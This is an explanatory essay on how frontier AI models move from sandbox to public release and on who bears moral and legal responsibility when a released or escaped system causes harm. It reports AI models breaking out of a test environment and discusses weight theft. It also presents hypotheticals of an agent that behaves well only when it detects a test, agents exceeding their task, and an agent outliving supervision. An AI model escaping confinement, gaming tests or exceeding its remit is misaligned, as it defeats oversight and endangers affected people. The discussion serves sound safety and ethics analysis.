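# Who is responsible when a powerful AI system is let out, and how release decisions are made

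## What does it mean to confine an AI system and to release it?

Confining an AI system means limiting who can use it and what it can access. Releasing it means relaxing those limits. Most systems are somewhere in between. A company may test a new system in isolation, then let its own engineers use it, sell access to selected customers and later open it to the public. At each step, somebody decides whether to relax the limits further. These decisions matter most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which are built by a small number of developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

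### Models, weights, agents, sandboxes and safeguards

A model is a computer program that takes an input, such as a question or an image, and produces an output. Programmers train it instead of writing its rules by hand. In training, an automatic procedure runs the model on an enormous number of examples and adjusts billions of numbers inside it, called weights, until the outputs improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes the weights as the strengths of the connections in a network loosely inspired by the brain. They matter for release because they are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model, study it and alter it. Everyone else has to send requests to somebody who has a copy. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but the finished file can be copied for almost nothing.

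On its own, a model only produces outputs. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and letting it work through many steps towards a goal with little human oversight. An agent can create files, act on websites or hand tasks to other agents. Confining an AI system therefore means limiting both who can send it requests and what actions it can take.

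A sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what a model can reach, deals with the second side. OpenAI describes the sandbox for its cybersecurity tests as separate from both the company's internal infrastructure and the public internet. Researchers still need channels to put tasks in and get results out, and isolation can fail at any of them.

Safeguards are measures that stop or detect harmful use or conduct. They include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering harmful inputs and outputs, and monitoring what users do. A safeguard's location determines whether it still works once someone else has the model. A filter on the developer's servers has no effect on a copy running elsewhere. Trained refusals are part of the weights, but the new holder can remove them with further training. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that anyone who obtained the weights of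 a closed model could strip its safeguards and redistribute an unrestricted version at scale.

### Five levels of access

The table sorts the possible positions of a model into five levels.

| Level | Who can use the model | What the developer can still observe | Can the developer withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated testing | A few researchers or contracted testers, inside a sandbox | In principle everything, as far as the logs reach | Yes, by ending the test |
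| Internal deployment | The developer's own staff and systems, for practical work | Whatever passes through its own systems | Yes, though work done with the model stays in use |
| Restricted release | Selected outside people or organisations | Requests and outputs on its servers, from users it knows | Yes, user by user |
| General availability | Anyone who signs up | Requests and outputs on its servers, often without knowing who is really asking or why | Yes, for one account or for all |
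| Open-weight release | Anyone who downloads the weights and can run them | Almost nothing once a copy runs elsewhere | No |

Outsiders can easily miss the difference between the first two levels, testing and internal deployment, because the public doesn't get the model in either case. In a test, the model works on artificial problems, while in internal deployment it works on the company's real code and research, often with privileged access. Internal deployment is still reversible. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff using a model built for long tasks saw failures that the earlier tests had not captured. The company paused access, added new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited use. Public release exposes a model to outside scrutiny, and companies often respond to the problems that people find. By contrast, *Internal Deployment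 Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that governments and the public generally cannot see internal use at all.

The word "deploy" has no settled meaning. In ordinary speech, deploying a model usually means offering it to customers. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies govern their internal use of AI, examined more than 20 legal texts and found that in most of them "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release. A few definitions explicitly include internal use.

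In a restricted release, the developer picks the users. Kate Conger's *Autonomous Threat* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos model to a small group of organisations for defence against cyberattacks. In general availability, the developer no longer picks the users, but the model stays on servers it controls. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that when Anthropic discovered people using its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, it could ban the accounts and report them. However, a company can only ban a user for something the user has already tried.

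With an open-weight release, such as that of Kimi K3 by the Chinese company Moonshot, the developer publishes the model file itself. Websites that host models can take a copy down, which deters casual users, but they cannot remove copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere. The developer also cannot make anyone install a correction. Experts differ on how much protection remains in such a model. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards in an open-weight model are "effectively meaningless". Bengio and colleagues report that many users have neither the skill nor the motive to remove safeguards, and that leaving harmful material out of the training data can resist later tampering ten times more effectively than defences added after training. But they also report that determined people can disable safeguards by retraining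 the model, so Cappos seems right about the users who cause the most worry.

The "yes" in the last column of the table also needs a qualification. A developer can withdraw access to a model on its servers, but it cannot withdraw what users have already obtained. A user can train a second model to imitate the outputs of the first, a technique called distillation. Some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. Withdrawing access to a closed model may therefore not undo the effects of that access, and the longer access lasts and the more people have it, the more there is that cannot be undone.

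### Where the idea of levels comes from

Public argument about AI release long treated it as a choice between open and closed. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) introduced the now familiar alternative, a gradient with six positions: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access through a simple interface, access through an API (which lets other software send requests), downloadable, and fully open. Solaiman based the gradient on systems that developers had announced between 2018 and 2022. OpenAI, for example, had already used staged release in 2019, when it released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months.

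Towards the open end of the gradient, outsiders can audit a system and do research on it more easily, but its developer has more trouble tracking misuse and enforcing controls. The risks are easier to manage towards the closed end, but a few rich organisations keep the power to build such systems and to decide what they do. Solaiman also doubted how well access restrictions work, because users can share passwords or screens, and can send on the weights if they have them.

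Two years later, she and a larger group revised this account in *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025). The paper separates what a developer makes available from what people can actually use, and divides the second into resources, technical usability and utility. For example, Meta had published the weights of its model Llama 3.1 405B, but running it locally took at least eight specialised chips, which cost $200,000 or more upfront, not including servers. OpenAI kept GPT-4's weights to itself, but any customer could use the model for $10 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input. The closed model was therefore more accessible to someone without a data centre. Accessibility also affects misuse, since a well-designed chat window helps criminals with little technical skill as much as it helps other users. High running costs are a weak long-term barrier because developers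 also make small models that imitate large ones. *Beyond Release* mentions one, derived from a strong Chinese model, that fits on a personal computer.

The table above also splits Solaiman's first position, fully closed, in two. The original position covers every model that stays inside the developer's organisation, whether it sits in a sandbox or writes the company's software. That simplification was reasonable in 2023, when the debate was about what the public should get, but it is less so now that companies rely on unreleased models for their own work.

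More recent proposals also make the appropriate level of access depend on the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes narrower and more conditional access as capability, autonomy and potential for harm increase. Anonymous users could use deliberately limited systems, while vetted organisations would get frontier systems under full logging. The developer would still be able to monitor, slow down, revoke, correct or retire those frontier systems. An open-weight release gives up nearly all of that control at once, which is the strongest reason to treat it as a different kind of decision from the other steps.

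### Three ways out of confinement

A deliberate release is a decision by people with the authority to make it. They may decide carefully or under pressure, and they may be wrong about the risks, but at some point they could have said no. Moving a model from the sandbox to daily work inside the company is also such a decision, even if no one announces it.

A model escapes when it reaches beyond its environment although nobody meant it to. It may exploit a flaw in the software around it or use a connection that somebody left open. Its weights need not move, because a model can act on remote computers through a network while still running on the developer's machines. In that case, the developer can shut the model down but cannot undo what it has already done.

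Although no one chooses an escape, it usually follows from people's decisions about how strong to make the barrier, what tools to supply and which safeguards to leave on. OpenAI disclosed that its models were running with reduced refusals of cyberattack requests, for an evaluation, when they broke out of a test environment in July 2026. In a separate case, OpenAI traced its models' internet access to an outside testing firm's mistake in setting up its environment. There may be good reasons for choices like reducing refusals, since a test of what a model can do is of little use if the model declines to try. The barrier may also have a flaw that no reasonable engineer would have found. Even then, somebody judged that the model could safely run behind that barrier, and it makes sense to ask what that judgement was based on.

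The remaining way a system can get out is for an outsider to steal its weights or an insider to pass them on without authorisation. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* raises the further possibility that a malicious employee could use an internal AI to send that AI's weights to a foreign government. For the developer, the result resembles an open-weight release that it never agreed to and may not know about. It is probably worse, because thieves lack a company's reputational, legal and commercial reasons for caution.

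As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a model's weights. Weights have leaked, however. In 2022 Stability AI was offering its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers before a planned release of the weights, and somebody leaked them after 12 days. The lack of confirmed thefts is only modestly reassuring, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place and the theft can go unnoticed. Security at the leading companies is also too weak to rule theft out. A Hebrew-language article, ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, relays a *Financial Times* report that new assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third of five security levels drawn up by the research institute RAND. That is enough against routine attacks but too little against the most capable states. Anthropic said it had delayed training its next model by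 at least six weeks and moved dozens of employees to security work. A theft therefore follows from a company's earlier decisions as well as the thief's own.

### Four senses of "responsible"

Somebody can be responsible for a release or an escape in several senses. Suppose a bakery's delivery van runs into a parked car because its brakes fail. The driver is a cause of the damage, but braked in good time and could not have known about the fault. The mechanic who signed off the brakes a week earlier without looking at them is to blame. The bakery's manager has a duty to keep the van roadworthy, met it by booking the inspection, and must now get the brakes repaired. The garage's owner, who was on holiday, may have to pay for the damage under vicarious liability, because the law commonly makes employers pay for wrongs that their employees do at work.

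These are causal responsibility, moral responsibility, role responsibility and legal liability. The list derives from one by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who introduced it with a story about a drunken sea captain (*Hart on Responsibility*). Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) adapted it to AI in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*. In their version, a person is causally responsible for an event if they were *a* cause of it, meaning a necessary part of some set of conditions that together were enough to bring it about. Both the driver and the mechanic meet this standard. Blame normally also requires some control over what happened and some knowledge of it, and the driver does not meet the knowledge requirement.

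It is less clear whether liability always requires a causal contribution. Porter and colleagues treat it as necessary, while *What's my role?* (2024) allows that someone can be vicariously responsible without having contributed to the harm. The difference can be small. In the garage owner's case, hiring the mechanic might count as a contribution if the threshold for contributing is low enough.

An AI model can be a cause and can have tasks, but Porter and colleagues hold that it cannot have moral or legal duties, deserve blame or owe compensation. Their moral argument is that it cannot choose to act otherwise, which a philosopher might contest. The legal point is firmer because no legal system recognises an AI system as a legal person. When a model escapes, "the model did it" may correctly identify the cause, but the answers to the other three questions are still people and companies.

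Responsibility often traces back to many people at once, such as the engineers who built the sandbox, the managers who approved the test, and perhaps a contractor, so it matters who had which duty beforehand. Porter and colleagues ask that a duty be clearly stated, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. An engineer who must deliver a product on time and also make sure it is safe is their example of a conflict. Anyone who has to meet a launch date for a frontier model and also judge whether the model is ready has the same conflict.

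## Why are people responsible for what a released system does?

When an AI agent breaks into a computer that nobody told it to touch, no person has chosen that act. The developer's staff may not have foreseen it and may hear of it only days later. They can still be to blame, because they chose to release the agent, or to run it behind a barrier that failed, knowing that something like this could happen. Most people would probably make that argument, and it is mostly right, but anyone who makes it has to answer a long-running objection in philosophy that machines which learn can leave nobody to blame.

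### Control and knowledge

Blame normally requires both control and knowledge. The driver of the bakery van had control but could not have known about the brakes. A passenger who sees a crash coming cannot steer. The knowledge condition also covers facts a person could have found out, so the mechanic who never looked at the brakes has no excuse.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza give the best-known modern account of control in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). In their view, people have the control that responsibility requires when their conduct comes from their own capacity to recognise reasons and act on them. Many other philosophers say the person must also have been able to act differently, which Fischer and Ravizza deny. The disagreement matters little for release decisions, since a company that releases a model could nearly always have waited.

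People can also be responsible for an event because of control they had earlier. A driver too drunk to brake has hardly any control when he crashes, but he had it earlier in the evening, when he kept drinking with his car keys in his pocket. Philosophers use the term "tracing" for basing blame for an event on an earlier free choice that led to it. Tracing works only if the person could have foreseen, when making that choice, roughly where it might lead. It doesn't apply to a driver whose friend secretly spiked his lemonade, because he didn't choose to drink alcohol.

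### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines undermine both conditions. With an ordinary machine, the operator can use the manual to predict and control what it does, and so takes over responsibility for using it. If a candle burns a house down in normal use, the person who lit it is to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is to blame, because no user expects a candle to explode.

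Matthias then imagines elevators in an office tower that learn from the building's traffic. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The operator gave no such command. The manufacturer had used a sound learning method, and the elevators learned the behaviour from data they collected after installation. Matthias concludes that the manufacturer could neither predict nor prevent this particular failure, and so cannot justly be blamed for it.

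Matthias describes designers gradually losing control over their machines. In a conventional program, a programmer writes every instruction and can find and correct every error. A neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI models, stores what it has learned in its weights, where nobody can read it directly, so the designer has to infer it from tests. Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, so some errors are a necessary part of the method. An agent may also act in places where its designer cannot see it or step in. The result is a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm for which no person seems fairly to blame. Matthias expected this gap to widen because he thought it unrealistic to give up such machines.

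Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applied a similar argument to weapons, using the example of an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. The programmers may have warned the army that this could happen, and in any case a machine that learns can make choices they neither intended nor predicted. Sparrow thinks it is unfair to blame the commanding officer if the aircraft really selects its own targets, even though an officer who orders artillery fire accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. He argues that the machine can't be blamed either, because blame makes sense only where punishment does, punishment requires suffering, and no machine in prospect can suffer in a way that would satisfy a victim's family.

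Sparrow and Matthias draw opposite practical conclusions. Sparrow holds that armies should not use such weapons at all, because a just war requires somebody who can answer for each death. His conclusion weakens the idea that nobody is to blame. If it is wrong to deploy a machine whose acts no one can answer for, then an officer who knowingly deploys one has done something wrong and had full control over that decision.

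### Blame for the release

The main reply to the gap follows from this. It leaves open who is to blame for the machine's act and asks about the earlier decision to expose people to it:

1. If people knowingly expose others to a serious risk that they could have avoided, they answer for the resulting harm, even if they could not predict its exact form.
2. People who release a frontier model know that it may cause serious harm.
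3. They could have avoided exposing others to that risk.
4. So they answer for the harm if it comes.

Matthias came close to this reply in a footnote, where he allowed that the manufacturer might be responsible for *selling* such elevators if the manual did not properly describe their dangers. He set this aside as a separate issue, but it is the main one for anyone deciding whether to release a model.

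The first premise is too strong if "answer for" means "deserve blame". Drivers expose other people to a risk of death that they could avoid creating by staying at home, but careful drivers who have accidents don't deserve blame. In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Maximilian Kiener discusses Bernard Williams's case of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Kiener thinks the driver must still answer to the parents by explaining what happened, showing that he took care, and acknowledging his part in it. He argues that people owe such an answer when they cause a kind of harm that they had a duty to guard against. Blame also requires that the risk was unreasonable, given its benefits, the available precautions and whether the people exposed to it had agreed.

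Premise 1 also needs to be limited to harms of the kind that made the conduct risky, though the exact course of events need not be foreseeable. A factory owner who stores solvent beside a row of houses is responsible for a fire, whatever spark started it and whichever house burned. Storing the solvent doesn't make the owner responsible for a visitor who slips on ice at the gate.

Matthias's own argument supports the second premise. If a machine that learns by trial and error will unavoidably make errors, its manufacturer knows this before selling the first one. He replies that a statistic, such as 97% of elevators running close to their best performance, doesn't guarantee how any one elevator will perform. But people who put others at risk usually have only statistical knowledge. We expect a vaccine maker to know the rate of bad reactions, even though it can't identify in advance which patients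 will have them.

Matthias's elevators also differ technically from a frontier model. The elevators kept learning after installation, so the manufacturer never had a chance to test the version that misbehaved. A frontier model's weights usually stay fixed after release, so its developer can test the same file that customers will use, although no set of tests covers more than a small share of the ways customers will use it.

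To count towards responsibility, a developer's knowledge of a risk has to be specific enough to point to a precaution. Knowing that something might go wrong isn't enough, since that is true of every new product. A test run in which a model tried to get round its network restrictions is specific enough. Published warnings can be too, if they describe a kind of harm and give some idea of its likelihood. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), experts put the chance that dangerous AI capabilities would lead to catastrophe within five years, for example more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion, at 21.5% on average, assuming no new precautions. Specialists in AI risk may well lean towards high estimates, but even a developer who thinks the figure is ten times too high can no longer say that nobody had raised the possibility.

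Matthias would dispute the third premise because he thinks society cannot do without learning machines, since simpler programs cannot handle tasks such as traffic control or medical diagnosis. Even if he is right about the technology as a whole, a company can still postpone a particular release or restrict it to selected users. Companies often add that a rival would release a similar model anyway. This affects how much good holding back would do, but it does not show that they were unable to hold back. When a system escapes during a test, the avoidable choice was made earlier, when people designed the test.

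The third premise is weakest for individual employees. An engineer who objects to a release and loses the argument can avoid taking part by resigning, but the release still goes ahead and the risk remains.

### Does the system's own choice break the chain?

Sparrow would still object to the reply because, in his account, calling an agent autonomous means that its actions come from it and serve its own ends, so nobody else can be responsible for them. He says the machine's autonomy breaks the connection between the programmers and the result, and compares the programmers to parents whose children have left their care.

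Some duties exist to guard against what others may choose to do. Suppose a nurse leaves the drug cupboard unlocked on a ward where several patients are being treated for addiction, and one of them takes a fatal dose. The patient's choice to open the cupboard does not excuse the nurse, because the lock was there to prevent that choice. In the same way, if a developer builds a sandbox because a model may select harmful actions, and then lets the model out, the model's selection of a harmful action does not excuse the developer.

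Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers can also be used against his conclusion. He notes that children make real decisions in battle without being fully responsible for them, and that commanders do not fully control the children they send. He infers that it is hard to hold anyone responsible for the deaths the children cause. Yet few people would blame a commander less for sending children. International law treats recruiting children under 15 as a war crime, whatever the children go on to do. The commander is to blame for handing life-and-death decisions to someone who cannot be held fully responsible for them.

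Even if an AI system could one day be to blame for what it does, that would not excuse the people who released it. Porter and colleagues deny that today's systems can be to blame, but the argument holds either way, because one party's blame does not reduce another's. If a shop owner pays an arsonist to burn the shop down, the arsonist's guilt does not halve the owner's. Blame depends on what each person controlled and knew, and neither changes because someone else is also guilty. Compensation works differently because there is one sum to pay, so each person's share reduces what the others owe.

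Unexpected conduct by another party can reduce a person's blame, because the person knew less about what would happen. If nobody could have expected the arsonist to burn down the house next door as well, the shop owner is less to blame for that fire.

### One release in three versions

Suppose a company sells an agent that carries out long tasks on its customers' computers. Three weeks after the release, while collecting data for one customer, the agent enters a hospital's booking system and corrupts it. Appointments stop for two days, and a patient who misses an urgent scan dies.

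In the first version, the agent had entered systems outside its task in 4 of 500 test runs. The managers saw the figure and kept to the launch date. If that rate held in ordinary use, 10,000 tasks a day would lead to about 80 intrusions. The managers could not have known which hospital would be affected, but they are to blame for the death because they knew what kind of event to expect and roughly how often, and they could have waited.

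In the second version, the company tested widely, invited outsiders to look for failures, and found nothing. No similar system had ever done such a thing. The managers controlled the release, but did not know about the danger and had no reasonable way to find out. They don't deserve blame, although in Kiener's sense they still have to answer to the family. They lose this excuse as soon as they learn of the incident, so if they leave the agent running unchanged the next day, their situation is the same as in the first version.

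In the third version, the tests found no problems because the agent kept within its limits only when something in the inputs marked them as artificial. The system in effect deceived its developer, even if it did not intend to. Sparrow raises a similar problem about a pilot who fires relying on a computer's display. If the display is wrong, perhaps even "deliberately" misleading, it is no longer clear that the pilot is responsible for the result.

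Blame depends on how much reason the person had to trust the information, not just on whether they were deceived. Auditors are not to blame for missing a skilled forgery, unless somebody had warned them that the client forges invoices. If earlier models had behaved better in tests than in use, a clean test result is weak evidence and the developer should have known it. The third version is then closer to the first. It is closer to the second if the developer looked for such differences with the best methods available and found none.

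### What is left of the gap

The second version best supports the responsibility gap, because someone has died and nobody deserves blame. But this is also true of many accidents that involve no AI. Matthias describes a space agency technician who loses a remotely steered Mars vehicle in a sandstorm. No one is at fault, and society bears the loss. The difference with AI would be that developers choose to create a large class of such accidents, spread through ordinary life. But once developers know they are doing this, the tracing argument applies again.

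Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* denies that technology creates any gap, describing moral responsibility as a flexible practice with several forms that people can extend to new kinds of machines. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci accept that there are gaps and distinguish four. There may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain the decision to those it affected, no official who can account for it to the public, or nobody who sees it as their job to prevent the harm. Matthias was mainly concerned with blame. In the second version of the hospital case, only blame is missing, and a developer with good records and clear duties can supply the other three.

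Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, propose a way to assign blame as well. Under their "blank check" proposal, a person of high military or political standing publicly agrees in advance to take responsibility for whatever autonomous weapons do, in return for the prestige of the office. They admit that holding someone responsible for an act to which they have no causal link resembles scapegoating, but say that the person's informed consent distinguishes the two.

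Consent can create duties to explain, compensate or resign, but it is less clear that it can create guilt. Someone who promises to take the blame for an unforeseeable accident has still done nothing wrong. The proposal suits AI releases better than war because an executive who signs a release also has the power to refuse, so the signature records control the executive really had. Having to sign also gives the executive a reason to ask harder questions first.

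John Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs somebody, and handing them to a machine can spare people a heavy burden. That may be a good reason to let a machine rank patients for a scarce treatment, but the developer is still responsible for deciding whether the machine is fit to rank them.

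A different gap arises when nobody can find the people responsible. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. They suggest letting a court seize the agent, as maritime law lets a court seize a ship whose owner is out of reach. This could get a victim some money, but it would not mean that nobody was to blame, because somebody built an agent that could keep running after all supervision ended, and let it run.

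Many supposed gaps come from how people organise the work. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues that any accountability gap from military AI results from a deliberate or negligent institutional choice and is not inherent in the technology. That goes slightly too far, since some accidents are unforeseeable, but Matthias has moved in the same direction. In 2023 he told The Irish Times that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules.

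### Reckless releases that end well

Suppose two companies see the same warning, 4 intrusions in 500 runs, and both release their agents. One company's agent reaches the hospital, while the other's happens never to encounter a system it can damage. The managers had the same control and the same knowledge, so by the two conditions they are equally to blame. Yet nearly everyone would condemn the first company more harshly. In the 1970s, Williams and Thomas Nagel gave the name "moral luck" to this problem of constantly judging people on what they cannot control, even though we think we should not.

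One response is that blaming the companies differently is a mistake, because the harm only draws attention to recklessness that was present in both cases. Another is that results matter in themselves. Kiener's distinction allows a position between the two, which seems the most plausible. Both companies were equally reckless and deserve equal blame for their decisions, but the first has more to answer for because it alone owes a family an explanation and help.

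In judging a release decision, how careless it was matters more than whether harm followed. Suppose a type of careless release has a 5% chance of causing serious harm. Most such releases will end well, and the company may come to see its carelessness as good judgement. But if it makes ten of them with independent risks, the chance that at least one causes serious harm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Anyone who waits for harm before assigning blame will miss most of the bad decisions, including nearly all those from which a company could have learned without serious harm.

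### Many hands

So far "the developer" has stood for a single person. In a real company, researchers run the tests, managers set the date, and a board may approve the plan. After a disaster, each group can offer an excuse that may be partly true. The researchers can say that they reported the result but did not make the decision, the managers can point to the board's approval, and the board can say that it relied on the managers' summary.

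The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980, writing about government officials. He proposed looking at each person's contribution and testing each excuse separately, because blaming whoever is at the top ignores what the others did, and blaming the organisation as a whole lets every individual off. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in the 1990s. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients in the 1980s. The causes included software errors, the removal of hardware safeguards, poor testing and exaggerated claims of reliability, and no one person caused them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that assigning responsibility gets harder as systems become more complex.

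A person can be a cause of a release that would have gone ahead without them. Suppose five board members vote on a release, three votes are enough, and all five vote yes. Each can truthfully say that their own vote made no difference to the outcome. If that meant they had not caused the release, then nobody caused it, which is absurd. On the account of causation that Porter and colleagues use, a vote is a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of votes that is enough for the release. Any three of the five votes are enough and two are not, so every vote meets this test. All five members are therefore causes of the release, and since blame is not divided among them, none is only one-fifth to blame.

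Responsibility is harder to assign when knowledge is divided. One engineer may know that the model looks for ways around its restrictions, while another knows that a test server has an open connection to the internet, but neither knows that the two together are dangerous. Neither may deserve much blame, and the question becomes whether to blame whoever had the job of bringing such facts together, or the executives who never gave anyone that job. A company can create this kind of ignorance by accident, when it splits up the work, or on purpose, by arranging for its leaders not to hear bad news. Kiener describes cases with so many contributors as having an abundance of responsible people, where the practical difficulty is dealing with them all.

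### Whom experts and the public hold responsible

Two studies from 2026 asked people to assign responsibility. Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's answers and reasons. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks, experts rated how responsible seven kinds of actor were, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). They rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

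The experts gave developers of general-purpose AI median responsibility ratings of 4 to 5 on nearly all the risks, and did the same for governments, regulators and standards bodies as a group. They gave members of the public affected by AI 2 to 3 on most risks, despite rating them among the most vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues warn that spreading responsibility over many actors can create an "accountability sink", in which nobody is responsible, and argue that the main burden should stay with developers and governments.

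These ratings are about who should deal with a risk, which is closer to role responsibility than to blame. Each score also combines who ought to act, who is able to act, and whose conduct contributes to the harm, so a regulator could get a 5 for its powers and a developer a 5 for having built the system. The panel was not globally representative, since 79% of its members came from Europe or North America. Only nine members worked at frontier AI companies, so the high rating for developers is mostly a judgement by outsiders.

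In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms, with phrases such as "how they think", changes what readers believe, including whom they hold responsible. Between January and May 2026, people in the United States without a background in computing answered questions, read a set of articles about AI and answered again. Some read versions that described AI in human terms, others read edited versions that did not, and a separate group read warnings about AI disasters. The researchers kept 815 responses after excluding people who did badly on a reading test.

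The responsibility questions described harms such as a restaurant chatbot giving a customer wrong information about allergies. Participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system itself from 1 (most responsible) to 3 (least responsible). Users had an average rank of about 1.7 to 1.9, followed by developers or deployers at about 2.0 and the AI system at about 2.2. The wording made no substantial difference. Even the disaster warnings did not appear to change the rankings of users and developers. The data were 4.8 times as likely if the warnings had no effect on the ranking of users as if they had one, and 3.3 times as likely for developers.

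The two studies asked different questions, so they don't show that the public blames users while experts blame developers. Hou and colleagues asked about harms that had already happened, and in many of their scenarios the user had made an obvious mistake or meant to do harm, such as by running a misinformation campaign. None involved a system that escaped or went beyond its task. Participants also had to rank all three candidates, so they could not say that the AI system bore no responsibility. In the restaurant cases, it isn't obvious whether the restaurant is the chatbot's user or its deployer, so two people who both blamed the restaurant could have given opposite rankings.

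## Are developers responsible in the way parents are?

Sparrow meant to excuse programmers when he compared them to parents whose children have left their care, since people don't usually blame parents for what their adult children do. But most frontier models are still in their developer's care, because they run on servers where the developer can watch them, correct them and switch them off. The developer therefore looks more like a parent whose child still lives at home, or like a prison officer or a psychiatrist, who also have charge of people who make their own decisions. Courts have long had to decide when people in these roles are liable for harm done by those in their charge.

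### Parents answer for their own carelessness

In common-law countries such as the United States and England, parents don't owe compensation merely because their child has hurt someone. The Illinois case *Lott v. Strang* states this rule and an exception from section 316 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American law on civil wrongs that the American Law Institute publishes and many courts follow. Under section 316, parents must take reasonable care to control a minor child if they know or have reason to know that they can, and know or should know that they need to. A parent who fails to do this is liable "for his own wrong", not for the child's, according to a textbook quoted in the Michigan Supreme Court's *Dortman v. Lester*.

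According to the Arkansas Supreme Court, a victim has to show that the parent had the opportunity and ability to control the child, knew of the child's tendency to do things that could be expected to injure others, and still did not take reasonable steps. A father who lets his son play on a motorway bridge, knowing that the boy drops stones on passing cars, has to pay for a broken windscreen, but he probably pays nothing if the boy has never done it before.

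American courts disagree about how specific the parent's knowledge must be. In 1999 Alaska's supreme court said that general awareness of a child's violent streak was not enough, and that parents must have had reason to see a particular need to restrain the child at that time. A few courts have resisted the whole approach. In *Crisafulli v Bass*, a litigant who wanted the Montana Supreme Court to adopt section 316 counted only three state supreme courts, including Montana's, that had declined to follow it in two decades.

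Section 41 of the Restatement (Third) lists parents with dependent children alongside custodians with people in their custody, some employers, and mental-health professionals with patients. Each owes outsiders reasonable care about risks that arise within the relationship. AI developers aren't on the list, but the section introduces it with the word "include", so courts can add to it.

French law is stricter with parents. The Journal officiel's *Loi no 2025-568 du 23 juin 2025* (2025) makes those with parental authority automatically liable (*de plein droit*) for damage their minor children cause, even if they supervised them carefully. In a 1997 ruling included in teaching materials from Panthéon-Sorbonne, France's highest civil court rejected a father's argument that he should escape liability if he could prove he had supervised and raised his son properly. The court allowed him only two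 defences, an overwhelming outside event or the victim's own fault. According to the sponsors of an amendment in the Assemblée nationale, a 2024 ruling extended liability to both parents even when the child lives with only one.

Even under this strict rule, parents stop being liable when a court or public authority places the child with somebody else. According to another amendment in the Assemblée nationale, this is because they can then no longer supervise the child at all. Parents remain liable if they arrange the move privately, for example by sending a difficult son to live with his grandmother.

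German law lies between the two. Under section 832 of the civil code, which the Kluwer Copyright Blog (2012) quotes in English, a person with a legal duty to supervise a minor pays for damage that the minor unlawfully causes, unless the supervisor proves that they met that duty or that the damage would have happened anyway. The blog discusses a case in which music companies sued the parents of a 13-year-old who had shared songs online. The Federal Court of Justice decided in 2012 that the parents had done enough by telling him not to. They did not have to check his computer unless they had a concrete reason to think he was disobeying.

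Developers also tell their systems what not to do, through training and written instructions. That might be enough under the German court's reasoning if the system has a clean record, but not if it has ignored its instructions in tests. The German burden of proof would also suit AI well, because the developer has the logs and test results, which a hospital would not have if an agent damaged its computers.

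### The parents of school shooters

The rules above cost parents money. In the United States, juries have recently gone further and convicted parents of killings their children carried out.

In November 2021, James and Jennifer Crumbley's 15-year-old son killed four students at his high school in Oxford, Michigan. His father had bought him the pistol four days earlier. On the morning of the shooting, the school called in both parents to see his drawing of a gun and a bleeding body, on which he had written a plea for help. They left him at school and did not mention the pistol. In 2024, separate juries convicted them of involuntary manslaughter, and each was sentenced to 10 to 15 years in prison. WHIO's *Father to be sentenced for murder in Georgia high school shooting* reports that prosecutors relied on the unsecured gun and on the parents' indifference to their son's mental health.

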